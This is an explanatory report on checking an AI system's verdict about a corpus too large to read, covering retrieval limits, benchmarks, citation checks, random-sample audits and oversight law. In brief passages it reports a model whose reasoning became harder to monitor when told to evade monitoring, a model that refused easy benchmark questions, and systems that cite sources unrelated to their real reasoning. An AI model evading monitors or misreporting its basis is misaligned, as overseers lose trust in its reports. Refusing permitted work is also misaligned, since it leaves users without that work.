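# How people can check an AI system's conclusion in a hurry when no one can read all the data behind it

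## What is being checked and why no one can read it all

Large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it, can now work through document collections that no person has time to read and return a conclusion the same day. *CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions a financial analyst with dozens of company reports and a legal researcher with an entire database of cases. Someone who has to act on the conclusion would ordinarily check it against the documents, but there often isn't time to do that before the decision is due.

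In this report, the *verdict* is the AI system's conclusion, and the *corpus* is all the data behind it. The *reviewer* is the person who must accept, reject or question the verdict, and the *time budget* is the time the reviewer has before the decision is due.

Suppose a regulator has to decide by evening whether to halt sales of a medical device. Hospitals and patients have filed one million incident reports on it. The operator of an AI system says the system has read them all. The system has set aside 900,000 as irrelevant and returned a verdict with three statements: twelve reports show overheating, none shows a death, and the failure rate is falling.

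At one minute a report, one person would need about 16,700 hours, or eight working years, to read the file. To finish within an eight-hour day, the regulator would need some 2,100 readers. OpenAI's new frontier model could read the whole file once for about $2,400, not counting the cost of its answers. A one-minute report is perhaps 230 words, or around 300 tokens (the word fragments in which models measure text), so the file comes to roughly 300 million tokens, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens.

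Human readers fall behind with far fewer than a million documents. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) studied an automated research system that wrote more than 166 papers in a little over 417 hours, and they already call manual inspection of such output "increasingly impractical".

### Three kinds of claim

The claim that some reports show overheating is an *existence claim*, meaning a claim that something is in the corpus. One item can prove it. The reviewer can read the twelve reports in twelve minutes and learn whether the device overheats. If two of them are about a hot storeroom instead, the other ten still support the claim. Those twelve minutes are also enough to check that at least twelve reports show overheating. They aren't enough to check that exactly twelve do, because any of the other 999,988 reports might show it too.

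The claim that no report shows a death is an *absence claim*, a claim that something is not in the corpus. One report can refute it, but to prove it someone would have to read every report, and the 900,000 set-aside reports alone would take 15,000 hours. A word search for "died" or "fatal" takes seconds and may find a report that refutes the claim, but an empty result is weak evidence, since a nurse may have written that the team "could not revive" the patient.

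The falling failure rate is an *aggregate claim*, which describes the corpus as a whole, as a count, trend or ranking does. No single report proves or refutes it, because each one moves the figure by about a millionth. A reviewer can estimate the figure from a sample, within some margin of error. A few hundred misread reports would do little harm if the errors were spread evenly across the years. A small, steady bias would do more, for example if the manufacturer changed its form last spring and the system recognises failures less often on the new one. Calculating the rate also requires the number of devices in use, which may not appear in the reports.

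The regulator can confirm the overheating in minutes, and it is a reason to halt sales. The other two statements are reasons to leave the device on the market, but nobody can confirm them by evening through reading alone.

### What the model received and what it learned from

There are two bodies of data that the reviewer has not seen: the corpus and the training data. The corpus is the set of reports that the operator supplied for this question. The reviewer can open any of these reports, but not all of them. The training data is the text the model learned from before anyone asked the question. Developers of leading models usually do not publish it, so the reviewer cannot open any of it.

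The two can mix. A model that has learned from news stories and recall notices about similar devices may give an answer that fits those, and readers can't tell from the wording where the answer came from. Training also stops at some date. *GPT-6 Astra*, a profile by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis of a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, gives April 2026 as the end of the model's knowledge. The model would have no information about a recall that June unless the operator supplied the notice.

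An easy test for such mixing is to ask the same question without the documents. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of counting over long texts, takes part of its material from a popular Dungeons & Dragons show whose fans publish detailed statistics online, so models might already have known some of the answers. To check, Bertsch and colleagues put 100 of their questions to three models, three times each, without the transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with an average of 3.3 right answers, which they attributed to lucky guesses at numbers and safe guesses about common dice rolls. The regulator could run the same test by giving the system only the name of the device and asking for its failure rate. If the system returns the same rate without the reports, the original figure may never have come from them.

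### How the text reaches the model

A model's *context window* is the most text it can take in at once. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) lists windows of one million tokens for Claude Opus 4.7, about 262,000 for Kimi K2.6 and 272,000 for GPT-5.4. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test on very long documents, lists one million for GPT-5.4, so a reviewer cannot tell from a model's name alone how much text went in. The regulator's file would fill a million-token window 300 times. "The system has read one million reports" therefore cannot mean that a model took them all in at once, and the reviewer has to find out what the system did instead.

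The crudest possibility is *truncation*, in which software cuts off whatever does not fit. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents whose input keeps growing, kept only the most recent part of an input that was too long. The model that judged US veterans' contracts saw only the first pages. In either case, the answer may not show that anything was cut.

*Retrieval* is more selective. Software splits the corpus into passages, searches for those that seem to match the question, and passes only these to the model. This works well for an existence claim but poorly for a trend. *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) explains that the answer to a question about a trend depends on every document, while the search returns only a few. In some of the largest tests by Lu and colleagues, the search returned fewer passages than there were documents, so a correct answer was impossible.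 Repeated searching does not necessarily solve this problem. When Bertsch and colleagues let GPT-5 search their transcripts in up to five steps, it scored 16 to 18 points lower than GPT-5 with the full text.

A system can also work through the corpus piece by piece and keep running notes, or summarise its work so far whenever the window fills, which engineers call *compaction*. Anything the notes omit will be missing from the final answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that each compaction can leave out details, and describes a new feature that keeps the earlier text searchable. The evidence on these methods is mixed. In *You don't need long context* (2026), compaction raised accuracy on a set of programming tasks by up to 4.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *AgentLongBench* (2026), where every earlier clue mattered to the solution, add-on memory systems mostly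 did worse than the plain model. Counting across a million reports is probably more like the *AgentLongBench* task than like programming, where an agent can reopen a file it has forgotten and seldom has to account for every line.

The best design for the regulator is a fourth one, in which the model answers a fixed set of questions about each report separately and an ordinary program adds up the answers. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could in theory solve the artificial half of their benchmark. It gives the reviewer a table with a million rows and eliminates counting mistakes, but the model can still misread individual reports. One phone call to the operator can establish which design produced the verdict.

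### How much of a long input models use

Finding a particular item in a long text is nearly a solved problem for AI models. In one standard test, researchers place eight similar items in a very long conversation and ask the model to reproduce a specified one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeds 96.3% of the time at lengths between 512,000 and one million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The long-context part of OpenAI's results table contains only this test, at two lengths, and the test is relevant only to claims that something exists in the text.

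Changing the question can make a task harder for a model even when the data and the right answer stay the same. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models lists of random words about 128,000 tokens long and asked for five consecutive words that met certain conditions. Then they asked for *all* such runs. Each list held exactly one, so the right answer did not change, but the model now had to check that there were no others. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 93% to 59%, and from 91% to 20% on a low reasoning setting. GPT-5.4's fell only from 95% to 93%. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to improve, which Jain and Velingker trace to its refusals to answer the easier version. The gap was wider on a harder pair of tasks, where Opus found a run of five words in alphabetical order 97% of the time but the longest alphabetical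 run only 23% of the time.

Near misses lowered accuracy the most. When eight almost-sorted runs were scattered through the list, no model found the truly sorted one in more than 2% of cases. When the same eight were placed beside the true one, Opus's accuracy returned to 98%. The regulator's file has many near misses scattered across years of reports, such as patients who died of the illness that the device was treating. Lists of random words overstate the problem, though. In lists from real documents, near misses lowered Opus's accuracy from 61% to 49% and did not lower GPT-5.4's. Many of the failures also came from a cap on how much text a model could write while working. Raising the cap helped GPT-5.4, but scores on the variants stayed below those on the basic task.

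An absence claim can also be wrong because a model fails to notice a gap in its material. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. The best model scored 71% on a measure that penalises both missed lines and false alarms, even though the input averaged only 5,000 tokens. When the researchers instead inserted foreign lines into poems, the three models they tested scored close to 99.5%. They suspect that the models' attention mechanism has nothing to focus on where text is missing, and scores rose sharply when they marked each gap with a placeholder. The models date from early 2025 and are several generations old. Models also make the opposite error, and might report a death that no one had reported. On *XL-DocBench* questions that the document could not answer, a retrieval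 system with GPT-5.4 was right only 22% of the time, because partly relevant pages led the model to answer anyway.

Results are weakest for counting. Bertsch and colleagues strung together short items such as text messages and headlines, each easy to classify, and asked how many belonged to each class or how the mix changed over time. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 91 to 62 out of 100, and GPT-5's fell from 86 to 46. The scoring is lenient, because a count that is off by *d* scores 0.75 to the power *d*. An answer of twelve when the truth is fourteen still scores 0.56. When the researchers supplied the correct class of every item, scores rose by only 1 to 11 points, so most of the trouble lay in finding and adding up the items, which an ordinary program could do. Some failures were at least visible, since Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45% of the questions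 at 256,000 tokens.

Errors also don't grow smoothly with length, at least in smaller models. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested whether a version of Google's open model Gemma could count twenty records. The model was right in none of 30 attempts at 5,000 tokens, 21 of 30 at 8,000, and none again at 15,000, and the researchers did not identify the cause. A reviewer who finds the system accurate on a small file has therefore learned less than it seems about its accuracy on a large one.

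The work of Lu and colleagues is the closest match to the regulator's problem. They asked questions about whole collections of financial, university and property documents and computed the right answers from a database. The machine columns below all use Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model.

| Size of corpus in tokens | Whole text in the window | Pieces with running notes | Retrieval | One human expert, 12 questions |
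|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 80% | 68% | 56% | 75% |
| 1 million | 51% | 45% | 17% | 50% |
| 4 million | does not fit | 22% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 million | does not fit | 11% | 1% | 0% |

The expert had 90 minutes per question and finished none at the two largest sizes. The note-keeping method can also be slow. With a smaller model, it averaged 789 minutes (about 13 hours) per question at ten million tokens, and the regulator's file is thirty times that size. Lu and colleagues recommend the method for very large collections, though reading the whole text worked better wherever it fitted into Gemini's window.

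Not every test shows a decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro was as accurate on longer novels in *SagaScale* (2026), and Grok 4.1 scored above 50 at lengths up to two million tokens in *AgentLongBench*. Length by itself seems to matter less than the number of things a model must keep track of. Jain and Velingker kept a list at 128,000 tokens but used shorter words, which raised the number of words from 26,000 to 60,000, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%. A million short reports is a hard case by that measure. The models in these counting tests date from 2025 and early 2026. Their successors are better at finding things and are probably better at counting too.

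### Faults that a verdict does not show

A wrong verdict can be worded exactly like a right one. In the regulator's case, any of the following could have led to the same three statements.

- The system never read part of the corpus. Truncation can cause this, and so can something as dull as three months of scanned reports from which the software extracted no text. The operator's total would still be one million.
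- A source was out of date. A hospital files a report of a battery fault, and two weeks later adds that the patient has died. If the system used only the first version, "none shows a death" is true of what it read.
- The system selected its evidence. The twelve overheating reports are genuine and all of them mild, while the severe ones sit among the 900,000. A reviewer who opens the twelve will find nothing wrong with any of them.
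- The inference was bad. Reports often arrive months after the event, so the latest months always look quiet. The system can count every report correctly and still mistake that delay for a falling failure rate.
- The stated reason was not the real one. The system may cite reports that played no part in its answer. Reading its written reasoning is an imperfect remedy: OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests that told the model to evade monitoring. That is evidence of an ability under instruction, and OpenAI adds that Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require.

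A reviewer in a hurry may also favour whatever the machine advises, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The choice of check therefore matters, and there are five broad views on how to use the few hours available. The first is to link each statement in the verdict to the reports behind it, so that the reviewer can read the evidence. The second is to have a person read a random sample of reports, drawn mainly from the 900,000. The third is to have other AI systems check the verdict and spend human time where they disagree. The fourth is to examine what the model relied on, by tracing which passages in the reports, or which training data, changed its answer. The fifth is that the evening of the decision is too late to start, and that the regulator should have tested the system months earlier on cases with known answers.

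## The case for showing a person the evidence

Finding a decisive document among a million is hard, but reading it takes a minute. People who hold this first view therefore want the machine to search and a person to read what it finds. In the regulator's case, reading the whole file would take about 83,000 times as long as checking the twelve overheating reports. The reviewer can see whether those reports describe an overheating device without knowing how the search worked or whether the model is any good.

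Supporters can add that people may know things relevant to the evidence that the machine doesn't. An experienced inspector may know that one hospital often files the same complaint twice, or that "warm after charging" is normal for this model of device. Keith Alexander, a former director of the US National Security Agency, made a similar argument in October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director* (2026), he expects engineers to eliminate hallucinations (statements that a model makes up) eventually, but he thinks bad source data will always be a problem and that trained people are the best way to detect it.

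Showing a person the evidence saves less time when there are more citations to read. If the AI's conclusion rested on 4,000 reports of minor battery trouble, reading them would take 67 hours at a minute each. The time saved also depends on whether the cited passage contains enough information to judge the conclusion. A regulator can read "Unit hot, replaced" in seconds, but may have to call the hospital to learn what was hot and why.

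### Who relies on a human reader

Companies that build AI search engines and research assistants rely on this argument when they put a link beside each statement. Armed forces rely on it for far more serious decisions. When the US military confirmed in March 2026 that it was using AI tools in the war with Iran, it added that humans make the final decisions, according to *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026), a notice from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A spokesperson for US Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, told the journalist Katrina Manson that its AI tools generate "points of interest". Manson explained to Texas Public Radio (2026) that the phrase covers everything before a decision to target, so on the military's account AI does not decide what to shoot at.

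Wanda Jones-Heath, the principal cyber adviser at the Department of the Air Force, takes the same position on network defence. AI can present the data, she said in MeriTalk's *DAF Cyber Adviser*, but "the human must always make a decision". Suppliers say they agree. OpenAI's national security principles of July 2026 describe its role as helping to inform military decisions and not making them alone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

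These assurances specify who decides but not what that person sees or for how long, and the argument for a human reader depends on both. Manson's figures in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) suggest how little time there may be. More than 179 data feeds flow into the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform. It could process around 1,000 targets a day before engineers added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Reviewing 5,000 targets for one minute each would take 83 hours a day, or about ten people working eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, it would take more than a hundred people.

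Manson also described an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. He had the authority to refuse but could barely see the evidence, so his experience counts against the assurance more than against the view itself. The AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that people under the pressure of war often approve such recommendations without corroborating them. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing in September had the same worry about speed.

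A near miss from the same war is better evidence for the view. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess the cargo and then to write up the result as a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air when an official looked more closely and found the mistake, according to Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*. A Japanese commentary, Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, treats the episode as both a success for human review and a sign of a serious weakness. Both readings seem right, because one official's check stopped the operation, but everyone who handled the report earlier had let it through.

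### What the law counts as human review

Lawmakers in the European Union and regulators in Colorado have tried to define what separates a real review from a click.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises the abilities those people must have under Article 14(4). They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, read its results correctly, guard against automation bias, reject or reverse a result, and shut the system down. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give this job to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

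None of this is legally binding yet. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including decisions about jobs, credit, education and justice. The duties for those uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July delayed them to 2 December 2027. The duties under Annex I, which concerns products that other EU safety laws already cover, now apply from 2 August 2028. A system that reads incident reports for a regulator may well fall under neither annex.

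Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that an inspector enforcing Article 14 can see that an employer appointed and trained an overseer, but can't easily see whether the overseer is able to overrule the system. Bauer also argues that this ability weakens when the system is good, which is plausible because a reviewer who rarely sees errors gets little practice at spotting them.

Colorado's answer is to ask for evidence of the review itself. On 19 November 2026 the state's attorney general adopted rules for a law on automated decisions that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article on recruiting, quotes the main provisions. Suppose a system ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a job applicant, and the employer looks at the result before or during the decision. Under Rule 6.2, the state then presumes that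 the result materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence of the following kinds:

- The person who decided made an independent review of substantial information other than the system's output.
- That person had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- That person had the authority to conduct a review and the expertise to understand the subject.
- The employer has made a decision that went against the system's output.

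In Rule 6.3's example, a hiring manager who reads work samples and interviews every candidate, as well as seeing the AI scores, can probably rebut the presumption if there is evidence of the review, but a manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot.

The fourth kind of evidence can be ambiguous, because an employer that has never overruled its system may have an excellent system or reviewers who don't check its conclusions. The rule could also tempt employers to overrule a correct answer occasionally so that their record shows some overrulings.

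The rules' practical effect is uncertain. Staney describes them as adopted but not yet final as of early December. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a court hearing a challenge by the AI company xAI has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. The presumption also applies only to whether the law covers a tool, not to whether an employer discriminated.

Colorado's time limits and its idea of independence would both be hard to apply to the regulator. In Colorado, a rejected candidate can ask for a human review, which the employer must finish within 45 days and without any help from AI. That is feasible because one person's application is short enough to read in full, but the regulator has a million incident reports. Independence would be even harder to achieve, because the twelve overheating reports are original documents but the system chose them. A regulator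 who read only those reports would have checked the system's evidence but would not have reviewed the device independently.

### How to check a cited answer

Suppose the regulator has the numbers of the twelve reports and an hour to spend on them. A careful check goes through four questions.

1. **Does the source exist?** A model can make up a report number. Staff can look up all twelve within minutes, and should do so in the agency's own database and not in the operator's copy. A real entry can still be a fake report. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that adversaries could use forged documents and synthetic images to corrupt the data that military AI analyses, and that mixing in open sources adds to the exposure. If anyone can file a report about a medical device, a competitor can do so too.
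2. **Does it support the statement?** The reviewer should read the original passage and the lines around it, because a paraphrase by the system may contain the very error that the check is meant to catch. Software can confirm that a quotation matches its source word for word, but it may not notice that "overheating" came after "no sign of". Passages that are only partly relevant need the most care, since they are what misled the model on *XL-DocBench*.
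3. **Is it current?** A later entry under the same case number may withdraw the complaint or add that the patient died. A reviewer in a hurry can easily skip this step, since nothing in the first entry hints that a second one exists.
4. **Is it independent of the other sources?** A nurse, a patient and the manufacturer may each file a report on the same incident. Sorting the twelve by serial number and date takes a few minutes, and might reduce them to five devices in two hospitals.

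Some systems add citations after they have reached an answer, so a source can pass all four tests without having influenced the answer. This hardly matters for the overheating claim, because if the reports are genuine, the device overheated regardless of how the system came to mention it.

### Citation precision and citation recall

Researchers who evaluate assistants that cite sources use two measures. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement beside them. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that have full support from their citations, among all the statements that need it:

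- citation precision = supporting citations ÷ all citations
- citation recall = fully supported statements ÷ all statements that need support

If all twelve cited reports support the overheating claim, the verdict's citation precision is 100%. Its citation recall is only one out of three, because the system cited nothing for the absence of deaths or the falling failure rate. If two of the twelve reports turn out to be about a hot storeroom, the regulator's reason for halting sales barely changes, but precision falls to 83%, and recall falls to zero on strict scoring because ten reports don't fully support a statement about twelve.

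Either score can also improve without the answer becoming more useful. A system can raise its citation precision by citing only the safest passages, and its citation recall by making fewer statements. If it copied an outdated sentence and linked to the page, it would score 100% on both. The scores measure whether the source supports the statement, but not whether the source is current or independent, so the reviewer still has to answer two of the four questions even when both scores are high.

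Citation recall is also easy to confuse with the *recall* of a search, the share of relevant items in the corpus that the search found. If the file holds forty overheating reports and the system cites twelve, the search had a recall of 30%, even if every citation is perfect. The reviewer can work out citation precision by reading the twelve, but has to look among the uncited reports to learn the recall of the search.

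Citations don't help with the claim that there were no deaths, because only a list of all one million reports could support it, and that list would save the regulator no reading. The claim that the failure rate is falling is a little easier to check, because the operator can supply the monthly counts and the formula. An analyst could check the formula by evening, but not whether the system had counted the right reports.

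### Fifteen thousand confirmations

A long list of genuine citations can also mislead, as an example by Andrew Moore shows. In April 2023, Central Command (CENTCOM) hired Moore, a former director of Google Cloud AI, as its first adviser on AI, according to its *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore* (2023). Around that time, he told Fox News that the military aimed to keep humans making the decisions. In his later example, a human is making the decision but asks the wrong question.

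A member of the armed forces suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may be connected to military activity. He asks an AI system to find evidence for this idea instead of testing it. Within seconds the system returns 15,000 items that seem to support it, but the house may still be the wrong target. Young Journalists Club, an Iranian outlet hostile to the US military, paraphrases this example from an interview with Moore and credits the Iranian agency Fars. The wording and emphasis may therefore not be Moore's own, but the reasoning can hold without his authority.

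The system in this story can do what the user asked, which was to collect what agrees and leave out what doesn't. It doesn't need to invent anything. A reviewer who opened any of the 15,000 items might find a real source that supports the statement beside it, and citation precision could be 100%.

Young Journalists Club adds, in its own comment on the example, that many of the items could go back to a single source, to duplicated data or to a chain of inferences that depend on one another. Suppose that a sighting of the pickup is three times as likely if the house is a military site as if it is an ordinary home. One sighting then triples the odds that the house is military, so odds of 1 to 100 become 3 to 100, or about 3%. Eight independent sightings of the same strength would multiply the original odds by 3 eight times over, or 6,561, and bring them to about 66 to 1. Fifteen thousand copies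 of one sighting would still only triple the original odds, to 3 to 100.

If each item of evidence multiplies the odds that the conclusion is correct by *r*, then *k* independent items multiply them by *r* to the power *k*, while any number of copies of one item multiply them only by *r*. The reviewer therefore needs to know *k*, the number of independent origins, but the system has reported the total number of items, which may be thousands of times larger.

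Even if all the items are independent, a search for agreement will find some for almost any house, because pickups are common and people come and go. The agreement supports the suspicion only if the suspected house produces more of it than an ordinary house would. A person can check this quickly by making the same request about a house that nobody suspects. If the system returns 14,000 items for that house, then 15,000 for the suspected one is very weak evidence.

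The regulator could be making the same mistake on a smaller scale. Twelve reports prove that some of these devices overheated, but almost any product with a battery may have twelve such reports in a file of a million. They don't establish whether this device overheats more than its competitors. Asking the system to run the same search for a similar device would at least give the regulator something to compare them with.

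### Asking for the evidence against

Supporters of showing people the evidence respond to Moore's example by proposing to show them the evidence on the other side too. The reviewer asks the system for the strongest evidence against its verdict and the number of independent origins on each side. Moore seems to favour something similar. According to Young Journalists Club, he wants people to be able to examine the chain of evidence and assess independent sources before they make the final decision. Collins (2026) reports in *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle* that Suitor, whose company sells AI to intelligence agencies, argues that reviewers should receive each judgement together with the origin of its sources and any evidence that challenges it.

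For the house, the request might be for signs that the pickup belongs to a family or a shop, or that children live at the address. It should be limited to the three strongest items. A system that can find 15,000 reasons to suspect a house can perhaps find 15,000 reasons to clear it, and a reviewer can't decide between them by comparing the totals. Models also tend to give users what they ask for, so some of the objections will be weak. The reviewer will lose a few minutes reading them, which is far less serious than bombing the wrong house.

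Counting origins takes judgement, because what counts as one origin depends on the claim. Five overheated devices in two hospitals are five pieces of evidence that these devices can overheat. But if both hospitals bought from the same bad batch, the five may amount to only one piece of evidence that the design is at fault. Rewording can also hide a shared origin. Intelligence analysts use the term "circular reporting" for a single claim that reaches them by several routes and so seems to be confirmed. AI systems could make this more common. If the false report about the Chinese ship had stayed in the archive, a later search might have returned it as a second source for the same mistake.

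Asking for contrary evidence is most useful for the claim that no report shows a death, because it produces specific reports that a person can check. The regulator could ask for the thirty reports that come closest to describing a death caused by the device, and read them in half an hour. The request should mention indirect wording, such as "could not revive", and follow-up entries filed weeks later. One report that does show such a death would refute the claim and might settle the decision that evening.

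If none of the thirty shows a death, how much that tells the regulator depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose the regulator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the file contains a report of a death. If the search would find an existing report 80% of the time, an empty result lowers that chance to about 17%. If it would find one only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 44%. The regulator doesn't know which detection rate is closer to the truth, but has reason to fear the lower one, because the system has already missed the report once if one exists. If it failed to extract the text from three months of scanned pages, a second request to the same system won't reach those pages either. To find out what is in them, someone has to open reports that the system did not choose.

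## The case for checking a random sample

The statistician's view is that the regulator should read a random sample of the 900,000 set-aside reports. An inspector choosing the reports would favour the kinds of mistake that inspectors already know about. In a random sample, every missed report is equally likely to turn up, whether the system missed it because of a bad scan or a nurse's indirect wording.

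Sampling suits a reviewer in a hurry, because the precision of a random sample depends on how many reports are in it and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. Suppose staff read *n* random reports to estimate what share of them mention the battery. If the true share is *p*, the typical error of the estimate is √(p(1−p)/n), which for 1,500 reports is at most 1.3 percentage points. The size of the corpus, *N*, changes that error only by a factor of √((N−n)/(N−1)). This factor is 0.9992 for a corpus of 900,000 reports and 0.9999 for one of nine million, so a sample of 1,500 would be almost equally precise for either.

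### The rule of three

For the claim about deaths, the regulator wants to know how much could still be wrong after a sample turns up nothing. Say that a report "matters" if it would have changed the verdict, and that a share *p* of the set-aside reports matter. One random report is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all *n* reports in a sample are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a clean sample would be a remarkable stroke of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance and take as the upper limit the value of *p* for which

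(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a disaster can't rule out a risk of 1%.

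*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) calculates exact sample sizes for such limits, including the 299 and 598 below. The other columns apply the limits to the regulator's case.

| Random reports read, none of which matters | Reading time | Upper limit on the share missed | Upper limit on the number missed, out of 900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
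| 60 | 1 hour | 5% | 45,000 |
| 299 | 5 hours | 1% | 9,000 |
| 598 | 10 hours | 0.5% | 4,500 |
| 1,500 | 25 hours | 0.2% | 1,800 |

Four readers could finish the 1,500 reports in a little over six hours, in time for the evening. One reader with an hour could conclude only that the system had probably missed no more than 45,000 reports. A sample of 1,500 would give the same 0.2% limit on the share missed in a larger discard pile, but in a pile of nine million, 0.2% is 18,000 reports.

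The 95% confidence level means that, whatever the true rate is, at most one random sample in twenty will produce a limit below it. The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every report that matters. If the reader recognises only 80% of them, the limit after finding none in 1,500 reports rises from 0.2% to 0.25%, or 2,250 reports in the full set.

### What a clean sample leaves open

If exactly one of the 900,000 reports describes a death, the chance that it is among the 1,500 in the sample is 1 in 600. A regulator who initially thought there was a 50% chance that such a report existed should still think the chance is 49.96% after staff spend 25 hours reading the sample and find no deaths. To rule out even a single missed report with 95% confidence, staff would have to read 855,000 reports. To rule out a hundred or more with the same confidence, they would have to read about 26,600,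 which would take about 440 hours.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no audit can do much better than a random sample. If two files are identical except that *m* of the discarded reports in one describe deaths, a reader who opens none of those *m* sees the same thing in both files and must reach the same conclusion. To have a good chance of opening one, the reader has to open a number of discarded reports on the order of the size of the pile divided by *m*. Choosing each report based on the previous ones doesn't help, because the guarantee has to hold wherever the *m* reports are. A word search may still find one of them, but an empty result doesn't give the reader a guaranteed figure like those in the table.

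For the same kind of reason, reading the system's own selection is no substitute for a random sample. The system kept 100,000 reports and discarded 900,000. Staff could read every report it kept without learning anything certain about the rest, because the kept reports would be the same even if all the discarded ones described deaths. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari conclude that the audit has to sample the discarded reports.

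A system can have a low rate of missed reports and still have poor recall. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 reports it kept matter. A clean sample of 1,500 can't rule out that it missed 1,800 others that matter. If it did, its recall would be 1,000 out of 2,800, or 36%.

Some statisticians object to using the upper limit at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for combining the sample with whatever else is known about the event, because limits meant to be cautious may backfire when people use them in later decisions. For example, every clean sample of 1,500 from a pile this size gives a limit of 1,800, whether the device is dangerous or safe, so if the regulator treated 1,800 as its estimate, it would halt every device. Experience with similar devices would give a better estimate, but using it would also bring in the regulator's assumptions about what kind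 of device this is. A random sample is attractive partly because it doesn't need those assumptions.

### How lawyers learned to test the discard pile

American lawyers have worked on this problem for four decades. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that match the other side's requests, called *responsive* documents. The collections are often too large to read in full, and the side searching them has an incentive to find fewer responsive documents.

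Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied a collection of almost 40,000 documents that a company was using to defend itself in a large lawsuit. Two of its lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and paralegals searched the text with STAIRS, an IBM program that found documents containing given words. The paralegals revised each search until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then drew random samples from parts of the collection that the searches had not returned, and gave them to the lawyers to judge without saying where the documents came from. In the 40 requests they measured, the searches had found an average of 20% of the relevant documents, and the worst had found 2.8%. The true percentages may have been lower, because the samples covered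 only the parts that seemed most likely to contain relevant documents.

The lawyers were astonished. They knew the case well, but they had seen only the documents the searches returned, and 79% of those were relevant. The searches missed documents that used other words. People who may have been to blame for an accident called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", while people who wrote critically about it called it an accident. For one request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and Blair and Maron found 26 more that led to further relevant documents. A device manufacturer may likewise describe its worst incidents in the mildest terms.

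Salton (1986), who had reported good results from automatic text searching, re-examined the study and listed ways to raise recall, such as adding synonyms and reducing words to their stems. Language models don't depend on exact words, so they should miss fewer documents because of differences in wording. But a reviewer who judges a model by the twelve good reports it found is still making the lawyers' mistake, because those reports don't show how many others it missed.

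Lawyers now commonly check a search with an *elusion test*. They draw a random sample from the documents that the process set aside, and count how many are relevant:

- elusion rate = relevant documents in the sample ÷ all documents in the sample
- estimated recall = relevant documents found ÷ (relevant documents found + elusion rate × size of the discard pile)

The test can mislead when people have also rejected documents. In the usual method before generative AI, software ranked the documents, people read those near the top, and the software learned from their decisions. The elusion sample came only from the documents nobody had read. Douglas Forrest, who advises plaintiffs' lawyers, gives an invented example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. Reviewers mark 250,000 documents as responsive and 750,000 as not responsive, and leave four million unread. A sample of 2,000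 unread documents contains 40 responsive ones, or 2%, which suggests that the reviewers missed 80,000 responsive documents and that recall is 76%. But samples from the other two groups show that 10% of the documents marked responsive were not responsive, and that 40% of those marked not responsive were responsive. Recall is then 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

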